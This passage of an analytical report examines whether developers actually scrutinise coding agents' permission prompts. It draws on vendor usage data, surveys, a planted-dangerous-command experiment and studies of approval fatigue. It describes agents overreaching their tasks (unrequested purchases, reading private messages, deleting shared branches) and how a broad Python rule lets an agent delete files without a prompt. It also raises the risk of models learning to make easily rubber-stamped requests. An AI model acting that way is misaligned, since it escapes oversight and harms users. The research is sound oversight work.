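Herley also thought security experts exaggerated the danger by describing the worst case, when users respond to the average one. If 0.37% of people fall for phishing in a year, the harm to a victim is about 270 times the average harm per user. Similarly, a developer who reads about an agent wiping a database and then approves another 500 harmless commands is responding to the average case.

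Herley's argument applies well to prompts for trivial commands, but less well to actions that could do serious damage, where the losses may be much larger than 33 cents a year and no bank will refund them. Herley counted all the direct losses from phishing, including the banks' share, and still found the advice too costly. A user of a coding agent can't assume that checking is also too costly when the risk is a leaked customer database. His figures are also population averages, so they are a poor guide for someone with unusually valuable systems to protect.

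Herley's argument has two further weaknesses. He acknowledges that nobody knew how often most of these attacks succeeded, so the benefit of much of the advice was unknown rather than small. He also treats users' behaviour as evidence that the advice takes more effort than it is worth, but people who had badly misjudged the risk would ignore it too. His calculations show that ignoring the advice could be sensible, but not that users ignored it for that reason. He also notes that the paper shouldn't encourage anyone to ignore security policies.

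### Rational workers, worse results

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formally models the conflict between worker and employer. A worker can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, with or without checking the result. More checking finds more errors but takes more effort, and the worker redoes the task after finding one. The worker picks the option that is best for them, but the employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

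In their illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer counts 30% of the worker's effort as its own loss. If the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile, handing over the task lowers the worker's expected results by 1.4 units (10% of 14). The worker therefore benefits whenever doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer loses 2.6 units (10% of 26) and gets back 30% of the effort saved. Effort never exceeds 5 units in this example, so the employer gets back at most 1.5 units and always loses overall.

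A better AI system can leave the employer worse off. Suppose doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort. With the 65% system, the worker does it by hand. If the system improves to 70%, the worker's expected loss falls to 0.7 units, so the worker hands over the task. The employer then loses 1.3 units and gets back 0.3, for a net loss of 1 unit. Workers who are good at checking don't cause this problem, and in the model the employer can gain a great deal from giving them AI.

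The change is also abrupt in the basic model. The worker's gain rises in proportion to the work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can reverse that choice. If delegating also has a drawback that grows with the amount delegated, the change is gradual, but some workers still delegate when it hurts the employer.

The model explains well how careful, well-informed people could end up checking too little, but it can't show how often they do. It covers one worker and one task, and leaves out learning, loss of skill over time, and customers or other outsiders. It also assumes the worker can find and fix errors afterwards, so it fits reviewing an agent's code better than approving a command that permanently deletes something. Huang and colleagues fit the model to data on one doctor reading 38 chest X-ray cases,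 whose success rate was 44.7% alone and 39.5% with AI help, but they present this as an illustration, not a test.

### Do users weigh the risk or stop noticing it?

The rational account assumes that users have a fair idea of the risk. The main alternative is that they misjudge rare dangers, or stop noticing prompts after approving a lot of them. The two are hard to tell apart, and a high approval rate doesn't help, because users would approve almost everything in either case. If 1 in 10,000 requests should be rejected, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them.

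*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested Herley's account with small amounts of real money. Participants had up to $5 in a simulated bank account and knew whether the risk of a "hacker" emptying it was 1%, 20% or 50%. They could add a second login step, a code sent by text message, that would stop either 50% or 90% of attacks. The study compared the value of this protection with the value of the time it took.

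In the first round, 48% of participants made the better choice, about what chance would give, and in the second round 58% did. People did better when the risk was high: in the first round, 63% chose correctly in the highest-risk games and 33% in the lowest-risk ones. The extra step was never worth the time in the lowest-risk games, so the people who chose wrongly there were being too careful. This counts against the idea that users always neglect small risks, at least when someone tells them the odds.

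The experiment also only partly supports the rational account. In a statistical analysis, people were more likely to add the extra step when the stated risk was higher. Yet the first-round figures imply that 67% added it in the lowest-risk games and 63% in the highest-risk games, which is hard to reconcile with that result. A participant's first choice was the best predictor of their second. If users of coding agents are similar, someone who turns off prompts for a hobby project may leave them off at work, where L is much larger.

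People can also misjudge how good they are at checking. In a series of user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed small errors with large consequences when they reviewed an agent's steps. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A user who believes d is 0.9 when it is really 0.136 will think a one-minute check is worthwhile above $16,700, when the true threshold is about $110,000. They waste time on checks and may let the agent do riskier things because they trust those checks.

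Fatigue may lower d as prompts accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who reads five requests carefully but approves the three-hundredth out of habit, and concludes that asking more often can make an agent less safe. The simple rule omits the harm that each unnecessary prompt does by making the user worse at judging the next one.

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers may instead have learned to expect safe prompts, since they were in an unfamiliar environment and had seen 50 harmless ones in a row. They also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. We would expect a rational user to check carelessly in those conditions.

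Anthropic found that in normal use, users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. So users still pay attention to some of the agent's requests. This fits the rational account, because reading a plan takes little time and can prevent a lot of wasted work. It also fits the fatigue account, because plans appear less often than permission prompts and look different. Many users probably reject a plan because they want something else rather than because it is dangerous.

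A better test would vary the stakes and the number of prompts separately. Researchers could tell testers the true odds of a dangerous command, randomly assign them a penalty of $1 or $100 for approving one, and place the dangerous command after either 5 or 200 harmless prompts. If users are weighing the benefit of checking against the effort, the larger penalty should raise the catch rate a lot and the number of earlier prompts should matter little. If they are tired, the catch rate should fall as the number of prompts rises, even when the penalty is large. Retesting users after a night's rest would help separate fatigue from learning, because tired users should recover, while users who have learned that prompts are usually harmless should approve them just as quickly as before.

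Users' reactions to an accident should show whether they had misjudged the risk. A user who already knew that about one action in 10,000 would go wrong has little reason to change settings when one does. If many users turn approval prompts back on after their first serious loss and leave them on, they had probably underestimated the risk.

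## How many users have turned approval off?

About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026, and most of the tool's users had silenced at least some of its permission prompts. Nobody has published the share of all developers who work without approval. The available figures come from different products and are variously counts of people, sessions or actions.

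| Measure | Product and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026 | about 20% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, among users with about 750 sessions | Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026 | over 40% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | Claude Code, June 2026 | 25% |
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Claude Code, June 2026 | 62% |
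| Active command-line users who had created an allow rule for shell commands | Claude Code, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Interactive sessions that started with all tools trusted | Kiro command line, one week, published November 2026 | 13.4% |

The figures by experience level come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the June figures come from Anthropic's August announcement, and the Kiro figures come from Giri and Raina. All the Claude Code figures are from before August, when Anthropic made its AI reviewer the default for many users.

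The 62% is a poor measure of how people usually work, because it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, perhaps for a harmless command. The 25% comes closer to measuring habit, though it leaves out people who switch to bypass mode partway through a session. Kiro's 13.4% also leaves out people who switch partway through, as well as users who had approved particular tools in advance through a custom agent. Some of the difference between the two products may come from this second omission, or from who uses them.

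### Why a rule for Python is close to no approval

In Claude Code, the allow rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any command that starts with `python` without asking. Python can delete folders, read password files, send data over the network and start other programs. The agent doesn't need to save a script first, because `python -c` runs code typed on the command line. If a user has allowed Python but still wants a prompt before `rm`, the command that deletes files, the agent can delete the same files with a line of Python and no prompt will appear. A sandbox could still block the deletion.

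It is understandable that users save such a rule, because agents run many small Python scripts and most are harmless. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node.js, which it considers essentially equivalent. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who created a rule had in effect allowed everything, and if they are shares of rule creators, about 24% of all users had. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

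Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python`, though they give no percentage. Such a rule removes the approval prompt and also lets the command run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start another copy of Codex in bypass mode. Staff at an AI company presumably know what Python can do, so ignorance is probably not the main reason for these rules.

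A partial outside check comes from UpGuard (2026), a security company that analysed more than 18,000 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. It found that 14.5% of the files allowed any Python program and 14.4% any Node.js program. These shares are well below Anthropic's 43%, but each file covers one project, while Anthropic counted anyone with at least one broad rule, and a person may have several projects. If each project independently had a 14.5% chance of a Python rule, 47% of people with four projects would have at least one. UpGuard treats files as people in its headline that "1 in 5 developers" grant unrestricted access. Developers who publish their settings may also be unusual, and UpGuard has an interest in making the risk sound large.

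### Growing trust, fatigue or different users?

The rise from 20% to over 40% with experience is the hardest of these figures to explain. Anthropic describes it as a steady accumulation of trust. Its main evidence is that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next. On this account, beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

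This is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. The interruption rate could double just because people had switched from refusing actions to interrupting them.

Longer turns also give users more actions to interrupt. In its later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that each instruction led to about 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. The study based expertise on knowledge of the task, not time spent with the tool. But if the two go together, the interruption rate per action falls with experience, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 133.

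Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. The list is incomplete, and some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but it mostly describes people directing the work. A user can check closely whether the code is right without watching for dangerous commands.

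The rise could also happen without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 20% of new users turn approval off on the first day and leave it off, the other 80% always keep it on, and the first group is three times as likely to reach 750 sessions. The share of users with approval off would rise from 20% among new users to 43% among those who reach 750 sessions, which is about the increase Anthropic observed.

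Selection on this scale is quite possible, because the people who reached 750 sessions were very heavy users. Anthropic's chart covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18. To reach 750 sessions by then, a person had to average about five a day. Someone who used an agent that much probably had more reason than most to turn off approval prompts from the beginning.

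Vendors have also blamed fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason people disable the prompts, Giri and Raina make the same point about Kiro, and Trębacz and colleagues say users switch to Codex's Full Access mode out of frustration. Each company published its account alongside an AI reviewer that it presents as the remedy, and none of the accounts includes data on when or why individual users switched.

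Anthropic has attributed users' turning approval off to growing trust in one publication and to fatigue in another. Both explanations can be true, even of the same person. A developer might get tired of the prompts in the first week but turn them off only after a month without an accident. To separate the explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and check what happened just before each one turned approval off. A burst of prompts would point to fatigue, and a run of difficult jobs completed successfully would point to trust.

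### How long agents run and how often a person is involved

Most runs are short, whatever the setting. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, and Anthropic gives it as about 42 minutes when comparing it with other measures. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

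Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from companies that track their engineering work with Jellyfish, finds a similar pattern with longer extremes. The median run lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. But some of the longest runs involved little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another only checked on something every ten minutes.

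Jellyfish also reports low supervision, meaning that a person was active for at most 30% of the time, in 83% of the longest turns and 9% of ordinary turns. This difference is partly due to how Jellyfish defines a turn. A turn ends when the user does something, so it can only become very long if the user mostly leaves the agent alone.

An agent can run for a long time with approval still on, and turning approval off doesn't stop it from asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's sample of completed turns, 11% of the agent's stops were to confirm an action before taking it. These questions give users in bypass mode some protection, but only when the model detects that it should ask.

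Anthropic looked beyond its own coding tool by examining 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Nearly half involved software engineering. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

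The 73% is an upper estimate, because Claude made the classifications, and when Anthropic checked some by hand, it found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Being involved "in some way" is also a much weaker form of oversight than approving the action. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones.

Even if only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, a job with 200 calls would contain 1.6 irreversible actions on average. Most would be things the user wanted, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's averages don't show how many irreversible actions went ahead without anyone seeing them first, which would be the useful figure for deciding whether to keep approval.

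### Why developers sound more cautious in surveys

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports a late April 2026 poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that 25% of sessions started in bypass mode. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that 62% of Claude Code users had tried bypass mode or told the tool to stop asking about a shell command.

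The poll's wording explains part of this. It asked whether people allowed agents to complete tasks without their intervention, and the answers in Stack Overflow's chart were never (36%), rarely (24%), sometimes (19%), often (15%) and mostly (6%). "Never" and "rarely" add up to 60%, not 63%, and the article doesn't explain the difference. It also says that 60% block agents from making unapproved changes, which may be the same answers described another way.

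People who chose "never" agreed that they review all output "before an agent makes any changes or accesses any files". Taken literally, this is stricter than Claude Code's Manual mode, which lets the agent read project files without asking. Over a third of respondents are unlikely to have set up something stricter than the strictest common setting, so many were probably describing a general attitude of watching over the agent.

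The answers also combine approval with supervision. Those who chose "often" let agents work alone on simple and complex tasks but watch closely and sometimes stop them, which describes a careful user in bypass mode fairly well. Someone who has allowed every Python command but reads each change before committing it could honestly answer "rarely".

The surveys also reached different populations. Stack Overflow recruited at least some participants through an open invitation on its blog, *Human input needed* (2026), and its respondents included students and academic researchers. Only 50% used agents at work at least weekly. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, 90% did, and 68% used agents daily. Growth alone can't explain a 40-point gap within a few months. The JetBrains survey is probably the better guide to how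 many professionals use agents, because it set quotas by region and weighted its answers to resemble the world's developers.

In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, respondents reported that agents fully wrote about 47% of their code on average, and about 22% of developers put the share above 80%. Among those who mainly used Codex, 42% put it above 80%, compared with 32% of those who mainly used Claude Code. These figures measure delegation rather than approval, since a developer can approve every edit and still have an agent write all the code, or use bypass mode only to generate tests.

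Even with perfect records, the answer would depend on whether it counts users, sessions or actions. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 10 always work in bypass mode and run 40 sessions a month with 100 tool calls each, while the other 90 keep approval on and run 10 sessions with 25 calls each. Then 10% of users have turned approval off, but they account for 31% of sessions and 64% of actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that most Codex Desktop use within OpenAI goes through the AI reviewer, but they measure use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, so a minority of heavy users could account for most of it.

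The share of actions taken without approval is the most useful of these for estimating how much harm might follow, because each action is a chance for something to go wrong. A survey that weights every developer equally will tend to understate that share if the heaviest users are also the least likely to keep approval on.

### What usage records leave out

Usage records avoid the problem of people overstating how careful they are, but they may not separate sandboxed sessions from those with access to the whole machine, and they can't show whether the user was watching the screen. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happens to the code afterwards, and its study leaves out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity. Automated runs usually have nobody to ask for approval, so figures for interactive sessions probably understate how much agents do without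 it.

Most of the detailed data also comes from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon decide what to measure and publish, and outsiders can't check the underlying records. JetBrains sells AI coding tools too. A company has reason to present its users as watchful, but when it launches an AI reviewer, it has reason to emphasise how many have given up on approval prompts. Several of the figures above come from such launch announcements. The numbers may still be accurate, and some are unflattering to the companies that published them, but the explanations attached to them deserve more doubt than the counts.

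### Could users safely grant more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar arguments. All three companies earn money when people use agents more.

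One of Anthropic's reasons is that the longest turns grew smoothly between October and January, without a jump at each new model. If capability were the only limit, a better model should have caused a jump. Jellyfish Research's later data look less smooth. The longest runs with Claude Opus 4.6 held at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes soon after users began adopting it, then settled near 90. Perhaps people were testing the new model. Either way, new models can affect run length, at least briefly.

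Anthropic's evidence from its own staff is more direct. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the product were improving during those months, and the staff were gaining practice, so the figures don't show that users could have intervened less from the start and done just as well.

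The comparison that gets the most attention is the weakest. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic points out, METR's figure is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that finished a five-hour human task in 20 minutes would look underused even if it was working at its full ability. OpenAI estimated that a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had requested work that would take a person more than eight hours, which suggests that the gap between what agents can do and what users ask of them may be much smaller.

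Anthropic is probably right that many users could let agents run for longer without making the work worse. But METR's tests don't show whether those users should drop approval, because they measure how often a model finishes a task in a setting where mistakes have no real consequences. A model that completes most five-hour tasks can still occasionally delete the wrong table, so a user with access to a live database may reasonably keep the approval prompts. Some of the unused autonomy therefore reflects caution that users would want to keep even with a much better model.

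## Do people read what they approve?

Permission prompts make users safer only if they would refuse a dangerous request. Most users refuse very little. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. Giri and Raina report that users of Kiro's command-line version approved 97.1% over one week.

### What the approval rate leaves open

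Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, but users who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones for other reasons, such as wanting a different approach. They would then approve 96.9% of prompts if they caught every dangerous request and 97.0% if they caught none.

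Kiro's AI reviewer processes every request in full. In a week of internal use at Amazon, it approved about 97% of the actions it examined, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Users approved 97.1%, but the people and actions in that sample were different, so the match is partly luck. Still, those users may have read hardly any requests and their approval rate was about the same as the reviewer's, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read what they approve.

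The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Refusals more than halved in about five months, which could mean that users paid less attention or that newer models made fewer unwanted requests. The spread of allow rules should have pushed the approval rate down, since these rules remove routine prompts that hardly anyone refuses.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it shows that users don't approve so many commands out of a general reluctance to refuse. But a plan describes the user's own project in ordinary language, which makes it much easier to judge than a shell command. Someone who rejects a plan because it would change too many files may still approve a command that deletes the wrong folder.

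### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people read permission prompts, researchers need to know which ones should be refused, so Anthropic planted one. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew the work only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

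Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Claude Code's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

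As the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, 11% of the dangerous commands got past the AI reviewer. Testers refused only 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the commands the AI reviewer blocked. The 5% figure is imprecise because it is based on six refusals, but it suggests that dangerous commands the AI reviewer misses are also harder for people to recognise. Having a tester check the commands the AI reviewer allowed would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

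The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or a growing expectation of safe prompts could explain the drop, but the late group may also have contained different people, since someone who approves everything in a second reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt or how many testers had reached 50 prompts by then. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would rule out a difference between the groups only if every tester got through the same number of prompts.

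### How well the 13.6% describes ordinary users

Several features of the experiment probably made the testers less careful than people doing their own work. They had little to lose and little idea which files mattered. The vendor was paying them to take part in a coding study, so refusing a prompt may have seemed like holding up the job. How much they knew about coding is also unclear. They are "paid developers" in a chart caption Willison quotes, but testers in the article's text. If many were not developers, some may have read the command without seeing the danger.

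Other features probably made the command easier to catch than a real one. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The command was also blatant, and since only the text of the prompt had changed, it presumably didn't fit what the agent was doing. Real accidents can look much more like the job the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it picked out branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. If a prompt had asked the user to approve that command, it would have seemed to be exactly what they wanted.

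The AI reviewer's 89% is also open to doubt. Anthropic built the reviewer, commissioned the study and published the result in the announcement that made the reviewer the default on most plans. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had designed the reviewer to block those kinds of commands. It also doesn't give the number of safe commands either side refused, and a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. In an earlier test, though, the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, which suggests that it didn't reach 89% by refusing nearly everything.

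These biases would have to be very large to reverse the result. If people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%. But the experiment measured what people do by habit, so it doesn't show how many they can catch when they try. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if a careful user catches far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

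A game gives some idea of how many threats people catch when they are looking for them. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), players decided whether to approve an agent's commands, and they missed about a third of the threats across 40,000 plays. The players had chosen to play a game about spotting threats, and some may have played many times, so two-thirds is probably close to the best people can do with this kind of prompt. The gap between 14% and the game's 67% suggests that attention is the larger problem. Knowledge also matters, and OpenAI lists lack of expertise alongside fatigue as a reason users approve commands they don't understand.

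Some of the players' mistakes came from ambiguous prompts. One disputed command involved `.zshrc`, a file of terminal settings in which many developers also keep passwords for online services. Whether it is safe to let an agent see the file depends on what the user has stored there. The game's creator concedes that several prompts were ambiguous for this reason, and argues that asking developers to make security decisions without all the relevant information is flawed. Users on their own machines know more than the players did, but they may still have forgotten what is in the file.

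Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where users had plenty to lose. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the sessions run under manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database. But a model graded the harm, and the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use because flagged sessions are much worse than average. It also doesn't show that anyone approved the action, since about half of active command-line users have allow rules, which let some actions run without a prompt even under manual approval.

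### Approving what nobody asked for

An independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), examined a different kind of mistake, in which an agent does more than the user asked. Yan recruited 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the user's goals and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

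Participants worked under one of three systems. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI reviewer let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. All other actions ran automatically.

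| | Approve every action | AI reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer group, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

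Few overreaching actions went ahead because of the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they decided on most actions as they came up, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants personally approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In the other two groups, participants approved every overreaching action that went ahead.

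Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but harmless. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as the table. Other approvals contradicted the answers participants gave before the simulated day about what an assistant should be allowed to do. The group with rules saw 56 prompts for overreaching actions that matched an earlier answer of "never", and approved 24 of them.

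The results cast doubt on the idea that people would read prompts properly if there were fewer of them. The AI reviewer group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and 7 of those 10 were for actions outside the task, yet participants approved nearly half of the seven. The prompts were worded the same way under all three systems, so the wording didn't mark these actions as suspicious. A filter that passes on only risky requests may therefore need to show users why it flagged each one. The simulated day was too short to test fatigue over hundreds of prompts. People who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each decision.

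It isn't clear why writing rules made people more permissive. Setting a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. People who chose "never" also dropped out of the later prompts for that category, which left a more permissive group answering them. But this can't explain the lower blocking rate, since that rate includes actions the rules blocked automatically. Yan also added participants to the group that wrote rules after random assignment ended. The gap was 25 points in the original random sample, though only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

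The study's percentages shouldn't be applied to coding agents, because its participants were not developers and their own money and data were not at risk. The participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts used plain language and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. They reported a high sense of control under all three systems, with no reliable difference between them. That finding probably does apply to coding agents, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they miss.

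### Browser warnings and app permissions

Browser makers had this problem long before coding agents existed. When a browser can't confirm that its connection to a website is secure, it shows an SSL warning. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval fatigue to users' habit of clicking through more than 90% of these warnings unread. The best-known field study found a lower rate. Akhawe and Felt analysed 25.4 million warnings in 2013 and found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the SSL warnings, according to Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026).

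Users in the same study were much more cautious with other warnings. They clicked through about a third of Firefox's SSL warnings. For malware and phishing warnings, they clicked through about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox. Whether people heed a warning seems to depend on both its type and its design.

Digital Applied cites a 2020 review in *Frontiers in Psychology* which found that attention to a warning starts to fall after two or three exposures, an effect psychologists call habituation. A user of a coding agent can see three permission prompts while fixing one small bug, so if the finding applies here, users see nearly every prompt after they have begun to tune them out. That may be why even the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it only 17% of the time.

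Android phones used to list an app's permissions when the user installed it. In a 2012 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues, 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Users of coding agents know more about software than the average phone owner, but the prompts they see are also more technical. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely.

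Better design can change how people respond to a warning, even if they still don't understand it. In 2015, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's SSL warning so that its appearance steered users towards the safe choice of not continuing to the site. They wrote that they had failed to make the warning well understood, but nearly 30% more users stayed safe. Coding agents can't simply copy this approach, because refusing an agent's request is usually the wrong choice, and a design that pushed users to refuse would mostly stop useful work. Such a design could still help with the few commands that are likely to do serious damage, as long as their prompts looked different from those for harmless commands such as `ls`.

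### Does using agents make people worse at overseeing them?

A user might fix the inattention described so far by taking a break or trying harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is a more serious problem. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on agents gradually lose the skills they need to check them.

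The argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does most of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet still has to take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow, and the person checking an action usually also wants the job finished. Beginners may never learn enough to recognise a mistake.

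Their paper reports no new experiment, and the studies it cites don't test whether developers will approve the wrong command. One observational study found signs that doctors' colonoscopy skills declined after they began working with AI. This is evidence of lost skill in a medical procedure, but an observational study can't rule out other changes over the same period as the cause. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

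In the most relevant study, experienced developers who supervised coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. So a user who rejects two plans and accepts the third may pay less attention to the commands that follow, because the careful part feels finished. The study shows that developers take shortcuts, but it doesn't show that their ability to check an agent has declined, since someone who has never used an agent might take the same shortcuts.

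The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment isn't evidence of lost skill either, because it happened within a single session. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to plant dangerous requests for the same users over many months and compare those users with similar developers who used agents less, which nobody seems to have done.

The claim is probably more convincing for reviewing code than for approving commands. Judging whether a change to a payment system is correct takes skills that people keep up by writing such code themselves. Recognising that a command will delete the home directory takes much less skill, and a user who sees hundreds of commands a week may even get better at it. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while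 an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is a good reason to expect people to find adapting harder, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt.

Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues suggest would be worth trying even if their claims about lost skills are wrong. One is to plant known errors in an agent's work and check whether the reviewer catches them, as Anthropic did with its testers. An employer could do this regularly and give people a break or more training when they miss an error. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. They also suggest that the person who approves an action shouldn't be someone who benefits from it. That would remove the temptation to approve actions without checking them, but users would have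 to wait for a second person, and waiting is one of the main reasons they turn approval prompts off.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk that careless approval could affect the agents themselves, though they do not report observing this. If a company trains its models on what users approve, an unread approval counts as positive feedback, and the models may learn to make requests that are easy to approve without scrutiny. If users approved dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 86% of those commands would enter the training data marked as approved.

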